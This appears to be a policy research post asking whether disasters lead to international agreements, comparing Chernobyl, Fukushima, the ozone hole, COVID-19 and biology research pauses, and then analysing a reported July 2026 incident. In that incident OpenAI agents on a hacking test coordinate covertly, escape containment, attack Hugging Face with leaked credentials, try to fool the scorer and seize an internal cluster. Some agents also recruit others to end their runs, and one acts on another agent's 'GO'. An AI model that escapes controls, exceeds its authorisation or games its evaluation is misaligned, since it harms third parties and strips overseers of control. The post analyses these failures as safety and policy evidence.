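Most plans for stopping dangerous AI, from MIRI's proposed halt to if-then commitments, count on a smaller accident or some other early sign of danger to help persuade people. A frequently cited precedent is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, after which governments adopted two binding treaties within five months. Few other disasters have led to action so quickly, and the Chernobyl treaties did less than people tend to assume.

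### How often disasters change policy

Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Earthquakes changed policy more readily than hurricanes, largely because engineers and seismologists had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby. Twenty years later, Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, added that people can judge how much an event mattered only after watching its effects, which in his work meant over the next two years. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but only with help from people who already want something done.

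The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock in Congress, which had argued about oil spills for years and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law. When people disagree deeply about a problem, each side fills the debate with its own explanation. The paper also cites research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity to change policy, and that experience of several events usually has to build up first.

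A broader study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covered 85 countries that had scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk. In some of these countries, floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards were unusually frequent or severe in 2007–2011 by the country's own historical standards. Those countries did not improve their scores more than the others in 2011–2015. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether hazards were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or money lost. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their usual level, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase of any country, while Japan's did not change.

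Japan's result also shows a weakness in the measure. After the 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, but a self-assessment of general disaster policy can easily miss such a reform. Natural hazards also differ from AI because governments cannot ban them. Still, the study is good evidence against the simple idea that worse disasters produce better policy.

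*Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of crises and found that 85% of them reported new or adjusted policies. That figure is a poor guide to the odds after the next disaster, because the review included only studies that examined a link between a crisis and change, and researchers seldom write about a crisis after which nothing happened. The review is more useful for comparing kinds of crisis. Financial crises most often led to major changes, while health crises more often led to minor ones.

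It may also have become harder for a disaster to hold people's attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the later ones. This is weak evidence, because each group had only six hurricanes and people may have started looking for news elsewhere.

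### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failures and operators' mistakes worsened a cooling fault. So little radiation escaped that AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued past warning signs, lists the harm as too small to measure. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an attempt to cover up a very similar accident, had opened 12 days before the accident.

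President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. The utilities had a selfish reason to take it seriously, since another accident at one company's plant could have put all of them out of the nuclear business. AI companies might come to see an accident at one of them as a similar risk to them all.

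It is uncertain how much of this the accident caused. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats it as a case in which the public successfully demanded legislation. AI Impacts points out that safety rules were already getting stricter and that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors, so the accident reinforced a trend. Historians of disasters often find the same pattern. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* questions whether anyone can tie a legal change to a particular disaster, because a disaster may only accelerate changes already under way.

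Other governments sent observers to Pennsylvania and read the American reports, but no proposal for a treaty succeeded. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed its voluntary safety standards, and from 1982 it offered to send inspection teams to any plant that asked.

Chernobyl was different because the fallout reached other countries. The reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusually high radiation. According to The Cipher Brief, Swedish officials found that the wind had been blowing from the southeast and asked Moscow for an explanation. At nine that evening, a Soviet news agency admitted there had been an accident.

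Experts from 62 countries then drafted two conventions in just five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a history the IAEA published the following year. Governments adopted both on 26 September. One, which took effect a month later, requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other, in force from February 1987, sets out how countries will help one another in an emergency.

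The experts could draw on earlier IAEA work. The agency had had a plan for helping countries after radiation accidents since 1959 and had circulated model agreements in 1967. In 1984 and 1985 it had published guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information about accidents, almost exactly the subjects of the two conventions. The Soviet Union was already an IAEA member, so no one had to persuade it to join a new organisation during the Cold War.

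Neither convention made any reactor safer. Cameron's *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* calls them a considerable achievement but says they reflect governments' determination to keep national control of nuclear matters. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants took effect only in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident, and works mainly by having governments review one another's reports every three years, according to the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes*. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. If an AI disaster followed this pattern, governments would quickly agree to warn each other about the next one, but might take a decade to agree on any rules for how companies build AI.

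The 2011 Fukushima accident received a 7, the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents and the same as Chernobyl's. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns, 2012) notes that it released less radioactive material than Chernobyl but was the only accident to involve several reactors at one site. That September, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the nuclear safety treaty to set stricter requirements for reactors. Several countries, including the United States, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

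The strongest responses to Fukushima were national. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power, and Germany went back to an early phase-out and closed its last reactors in 2023. There may have been no quick treaty partly because the treaties that could be agreed quickly had already been adopted after Chernobyl. EUIdeas' *Learning from Chornobyl?* reports that the alert system the IAEA built on those conventions helped other countries respond. The remaining question was binding safety standards, and governments were unwilling to give up control over those, as they had been in 1986.

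### The ozone layer, Cuba and COVID-19

The most successful environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol, came 13 years after scientists identified the threat it addresses. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider controls for years. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but did not require any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

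The diplomacy that led to the Montreal Protocol started well before the ozone hole was discovered, though the discovery must have made the issue feel more urgent. When the diplomats met in Montreal, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole, and the research flights that would settle the question were still under way. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed the hole and relied on models of global ozone loss.

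The Montreal Protocol also had industry support. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them, and it supported international limits. CFCs made up only about 2% of its revenue. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments tightened it repeatedly as the science improved. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. Worldwide use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 98% since 1990.

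The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best example of a near miss. When American spies discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Air strikes could easily have led to escalation. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In August they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

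The hotline was clearly a response to the crisis, but the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, mostly because radioactive fallout alarmed people. They had also voluntarily stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests because the countries could not agree on inspections, and they continued those tests for decades. The Soviet Union also built nuclear missiles rapidly in the years after the crisis. The same scare was followed by both restraint and an arms race, and an AI scare could be too, if the country that fared worse decided it had been too weak.

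COVID-19 killed millions of people across nearly every country, and few events could have shown a shared danger more clearly. Earlier outbreaks had led to little. Governments revised the International Health Regulations after SARS in 2003, but they adopted no new binding agreement after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

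The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and the United States is not taking part. The hardest question was how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, and governments left it for later talks. They also never agreed on whether the virus spread naturally from animals or came from an accident at a Chinese laboratory, and this dispute made it harder for China and the United States to cooperate.

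DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the usual sense, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one place. It still dominated Congress's attention. But by early 2021, when the paper was written, Congress had spent heavily on relief without passing reforms that might prevent another pandemic. While a crisis continues, politicians are busy dealing with the damage. If AI causes harm gradually, in many countries and from causes that people dispute, COVID-19 will be a better guide than Chernobyl.

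### Two pauses in biological research

None of these disasters led governments to pause research. Biologists have paused research at least twice, both times without waiting for a catastrophe.

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other scientists were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

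Nobody had the power to enforce this. But few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and many of the field's leaders had signed the letter. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought the most dangerous experiments should wait.

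The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them. Congress considered several bills to regulate everyone and passed none. Over the next few years experiments revealed no special danger, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, then resumed. In the summer of 2014 a series of mistakes at government laboratories became public. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and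 someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus.

That October the White House stopped funding new gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous to mammals, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause too. The government could enforce the funding ban by not paying, but this gave it no control over privately or foreign-funded work. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which the NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for grants of this kind. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

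Both pauses were narrow, and people knew roughly what had to happen before work could restart. Scientists agreed on precautions at Asilomar after seven months, while the government took three years to design its review. Asilomar is the more encouraging precedent, because scientists acted on a danger that nobody had yet observed. But they had little money at stake. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and a voluntary pause probably would not have held for long once several such companies were competing. Frontier AI companies are already competing, and they don't depend on government grants.

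### Do five conditions explain the results?

Researchers trying to predict how governments would respond to an AI disaster have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution can bring governments together and draft a text, everyone can see what caused the harm, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and someone has a workable solution ready. The table applies these conditions to all eight cases, including the two research pauses, although nobody sought a treaty in those.

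| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | US reforms, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions in 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Non-binding plan in 6 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding protocol in 28 months |
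| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Only threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline in 8 months, partial test ban in 9 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty adopted after 5 years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | No harm yet | Only feared | Yes, among scientists | Partly | Voluntary pause, then US rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Only feared | Partly | No | US funding pause, then case-by-case review |

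Chernobyl fits the conditions perfectly, as expected, because people usually have it in mind when they list them. Three Mile Island also fits well. The other cases fit less well. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, and the Soviet Union and the United States reached two agreements after the Cuban missile crisis, which physically harmed no one outside Cuba. After COVID-19, governments adopted a treaty even though they disagreed about the cause and much else, which suggests that missing conditions may make an agreement slow and weak without preventing it.

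Fukushima is the hardest case for the list to explain. The IAEA already existed, the cause was obvious, and Switzerland had made a proposal. Some harm also crossed borders, since contaminated water reached other Pacific coasts, though it was far less than the harm from Chernobyl's fallout over Europe in 1986. The list's main explanation for the failure to agree on binding rules is that the politics were not aligned. This is close to circular, because the easiest way to tell whether governments were ready to agree is to see whether they did. The condition would be useful for forecasting only if it could be measured beforehand, for example by what each government had said about binding rules before the accident.

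Of the five conditions, existing institutions and ready solutions fit the record best. All four events that led to binding agreements had at least some of each. But so did Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which led to no such agreements, so these two conditions look necessary at most, and four events are too few to be confident even of that. AI had no equivalent of the IAEA when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

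### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who write about warning shots picked these cases because they are famous, and they already knew how each one ended, which makes it easy to find reasons for the outcome. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. The industry body formed after Three Mile Island became the model for an international one after Chernobyl, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl changed what governments still needed to do after Fukushima.

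The bigger problem is that none of these hazards was also the most valuable product in the economy. Governments could phase out CFCs because a refrigerator works just as well with a different gas. Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of electricity, at some cost. A company that stops training more capable AI models has nothing else to sell that investors would value as highly, and its government may believe that national security depends on those models.

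Still, governments have sometimes controlled large and profitable industries after a disaster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by July 2010 Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the biggest overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s. This fits Capano and colleagues' finding about financial crises. But not all of these controls lasted. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest rules, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed in 2023.

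Aviation regulators have acted even faster. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the first off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the day after the second crash and the United States two days later, although it was Boeing's best-selling aircraft. American airlines could not fly passengers on it again until November 2020, when regulators approved changes to its software and pilot training. The regulators needed no new law or treaty, because they already had the power to ground an unsafe aircraft and knew how to decide when it could fly again.

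That precedent fits a shutdown of one AI model better than a halt to the whole technology. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, and nobody proposed to stop building planes. Two crashes of the same aircraft model in five months also left little doubt about where to look for the fault, whereas people may argue for months about why an AI system misbehaved.

### What to prepare before a crisis

After a disaster, governments tend to adopt proposals that already exist. After Chernobyl in 1986, they agreed to notify and assist each other in nuclear accidents because the IAEA already had guidelines on both. In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill to regulate the drug industry when news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed a version in 1962, and since then companies have had to prove that a new drug works before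 they can sell it. ControlAI wants to put a similar burden of proof on AI developers.

People who want a pause or a halt therefore have good reason to finish their drafts now. If the only well-developed proposal when a crisis comes is a duty to report incidents, governments will probably adopt that and feel they have acted. MIRI's draft agreement exists, but few officials have tested whether it would work or what it would cost. Governments had already tested the IAEA's guidelines in this way before anyone needed them.

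Opponents can prepare as well. Birkland observes that after an event, they try to delay action until the public starts to notice what the remedy would cost. For AI those costs could be very large, and a proposal is easier to defeat if its costs become clear only after the crisis, so supporters of a pause would do well to have an honest estimate ready.

Identifying a clear cause also takes preparation. Sweden could trace the Chernobyl fallout in 1986 because it had working radiation monitors and weather records. The equivalent for AI would be detailed logs of what each agent did, kept where the company could not alter them, and independent investigators with the right to read them. These would be useful even to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

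Governments can also agree on something modest early and strengthen it later, as they did for the ozone layer, but this takes time. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's calculation and the Montreal Protocol, and nine more before rich countries stopped producing CFCs. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters expect unless there is a deliberate slowdown, the powers regulators already have will matter more than any treaty, as they did for the 737 MAX.

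More cases would help if researchers did not choose them by outcome. They could list every accident above a certain level of harm in several industries, and have people who did not know the outcomes score the five conditions. The list would include the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The leak stayed within one country and led to no quick treaty, as the cross-border condition predicts. The most informative cases for AI would come from industries that were growing fast, had no substitute for their product and faced strong foreign competition. If disasters in such industries usually led to lasting controls, waiting for a warning shot would look much less reckless. Cases where a good proposal was ready and still failed, like the Swiss amendment after Fukushima, would also be useful because they would show how much preparation can achieve when powerful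 governments do not want to be bound.

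## Whether people agree that a warning is a warning: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Unlike a reactor explosion, which is a disaster in itself, a warning shot matters mostly for what it suggests about a larger danger still to come. People can agree on every detail of an event and still disagree about what it suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI came to call this a warning shot. Others saw an ordinary security failure that the company had turned into an advertisement.

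### Why a warning might not register

People conclude that an event is a warning shot based partly on what they already believe. If an AI agent gets out of the isolated system where its developer put it, someone who already expects capable AI to resist control will see an early example of that, while someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will see a badly built enclosure. Neither is ignoring the facts, but they expect different things to happen next. An event therefore mostly influences people who already understand the danger it points to and have some idea what to do about it. Campaigners who hope a small disaster will persuade the public may find that it just confuses people.

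People also get used to alarming news. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Once people have dismissed an alarm that came too early, it is hard to raise the same alarm again. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that few people cared when OpenAI's o1 model hacked its way to victory in a capture-the-flag contest. Its successors were doing something close to that in July 2026.

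Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lessons from a disaster caused by weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could reply that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies needed to hurry to build better defences. In the same supplement, however, the two point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one.

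*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes an experiment in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people what would change their minds about AI risk. The participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

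The forecasters also considered how certain events would change their estimates, and the sceptics responded more to evidence of what an AI could do than to the number of people it had killed. They raised their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25% when they imagined a series of worsening AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They raised it from about 0.1% to 1% when they imagined evaluators finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

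The sceptics may be less stubborn than their small response to hypothetical mass deaths suggests. A sceptic who expects governments to react strongly to a disaster would see AI as more dangerous but a later catastrophe as less likely, and the two effects partly cancel out. The study is also tiny, and people are not very good at predicting how they would feel after an event they have only imagined. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a disaster would settle the argument, because the participants' job was to change their minds when the evidence changed.

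### What the agents did

In July the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a short piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to find out the most its models were capable of, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

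The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The fullest outside account of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of the tasks found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking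 for ways to fool it. Some reached the internet and found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. About 700 agents then joined an attack on the company, mostly to find out how the scoring program worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and stayed out. Another hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company. It carried on after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Agents also recruited others to end their own runs early, even though this would probably make them fail, so that the group could learn about the scorer.

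The harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but reports no sign that it altered the public models and data that users download. OpenAI later added that its agents had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to OpenAI (2026), they had also used accounts on four other online services. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents returned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one cluster of computers.

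The dates below come from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff look into it and advise that the run need not stop |
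| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service | OpenAI repairs it, but the leaders of the response do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and reports it to law enforcement | It knows the attacker is a system of AI agents, but not whose |
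| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and traces it to its own agents | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI and METR both say that the attack happened during testing, though some commentators describe it as a training session. The behaviour behind it began earlier, in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. A company can fix the test by building a better enclosure, but that wouldn't remove a habit learned in training, which the model can take into any setting.

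### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days. The company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of this analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the rest, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

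OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR says it noted wherever a removal mattered to its conclusions. The agreement excluded the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that it considered this when wording and editing its findings, though it stands by its conclusions.

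Even so, outside scrutiny changed the account of the incident. In July OpenAI said that the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, a stranger and slightly more worrying aim because it led them to practise falsifying records. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) also reports that the attack had previously seemed to be the work of one or two agents.

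### Warning shot, near miss or bad security?

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" from the start, and by 26 August it was using the words "warning shot". OpenAI thinks the incident shows that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody told them to do. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. Under a new rule, if staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause whatever set it off. The incident therefore led to a pause and something like an if-then commitment, but both were within one company, which set its own terms.

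In his September essay, Amodei treated the incident as a near miss. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to face what had happened.

Many security experts were unimpressed. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep, who pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the first warnings. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker and security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Higgins goes further and argues that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, and that either they had permission to reach Hugging Face or OpenAI had restricted them badly.

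The evidence supports only part of this, because bad security explains how the agents got out but not what they did afterwards. OpenAI had restricted the agents badly, and its staff missed or dismissed several signs of trouble. But it had not told these agents to work together, and METR found that many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* adds that the test's designers normally instruct agents to use the weakness they have been given. Unless OpenAI had rewritten those instructions, it plainly had not asked the agents to attack another company.

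The publicity argument is also weaker than it sounds, because a company gains nothing by admitting that its staff saw the problem in May and let a run continue in June.

Part of the disagreement is about language. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a very popular summary in which three secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objected to words that made the agents sound like a people with a history. He did not deny that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things or that companies needed much better ways of containing them.

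This objection is fair but can go too far, as when Higgins mocks Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, for writing that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze" agents. Lieu's description is lurid, but he did not make up the behaviour. METR found that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and by "kamikaze" Lieu presumably meant the agents that ended their own runs for the group.

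The incident is good evidence that training can produce behaviour that no developer intended, and that many agents together can do things none could do alone. Some agents even stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which looks a little like the gathering of power in the argument that AI could cause extinction. But the agents did all of this to get a better test score, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI also found that they became more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests. Kapoor and Narayanan can reasonably cite both results to support their view that known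 precautions would have been enough, though the results are less reassuring about whether companies will use those precautions.

### The fight over open models

Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that a warning would be used to argue for something else, and this happened within a week. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading commercial models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and advised others to have such a model ready.

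Companies that favour open models used this to support their case. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that dozens of them, led by NVIDIA, formed an alliance to build open tools for cyberdefence. Many had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter later, but Anthropic did not.

Many people who worry about AI safety drew the opposite conclusion. Open models are perhaps three to six months behind the best closed ones, so before long anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Both sides were partly right, because defenders need models that will help them and so do attackers. But they were arguing about who should have powerful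 models, which is a different question from whether companies should keep making them more powerful.

### From a security story to a political one

In July the incident was mainly a story for people who already followed AI. On the 24th an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "an important moment for AI safety" and promised a technical report, without giving a date. The next day Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyberdefence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's engineers described how the agents had communicated and then attacked the company itself.

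The reports of 26 August added numbers and memorable quotations to the story, and Patel's summary followed within days. Seth's reply to the summary had 685,000 views by 31 August, when Marcus wrote about it. In the second week of September, TIME published an article about AI forming its own societies, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed human decisions for the break-in. Amodei's essay and the other company heads' endorsements came on 12 September.

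That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, so Coxon's resignation helped widen the story from one company's security to the whole industry and the risk of extinction.

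On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests needed to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026) argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI's management should be replaced. The Times report was the best evidence yet for those who blamed human decisions. It was also good evidence for a slowdown, since the executives had cited speed as their reason for not stopping to fix the problem.

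The incident, the essays and the resignation came too close together to tell how much each contributed to the attention. But the order of events suggests that the break-in mattered less by itself than for how people interpreted it afterwards. It got little attention outside the industry until investigators published details and insiders said what they thought the details meant. Birkland found much the same with natural disasters.

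### How the incident compares with earlier disasters

The incident largely failed to meet the five conditions that seem to help countries reach an international agreement. AI had no equivalent of the IAEA. The harm fell mainly on two companies, and hardly anyone in any country felt it. Solutions were only partly ready. MIRI's draft treaty was far more drastic than the incident seemed to call for, and the employees who signed the July statement were still asking for tools that nobody had built. The politics were at best mixed. Members of Congress introduced bills that autumn, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but by early December nobody had adopted a binding limit.

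The condition about a clear cause is harder to score. Everyone knew which company was responsible within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, but people were still arguing in October about what had gone wrong. Even identifying the company so quickly depended on OpenAI. Unlike the Swedish officials who traced the Chernobyl fallout, Hugging Face could not identify the source by itself, even with a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, so OpenAI could perhaps have kept quiet for some time.

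So the incident is a poor test of whether a serious AI disaster would lead to a treaty. The conditions predicted no quick agreement and there was none, but the small amount of harm would explain that just as well. The attack on Hugging Face caused no shortages for people outside the industry. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, was technically much less remarkable, but the White House got involved within days because drivers could not buy petrol.

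### What would make the next warning harder to dispute

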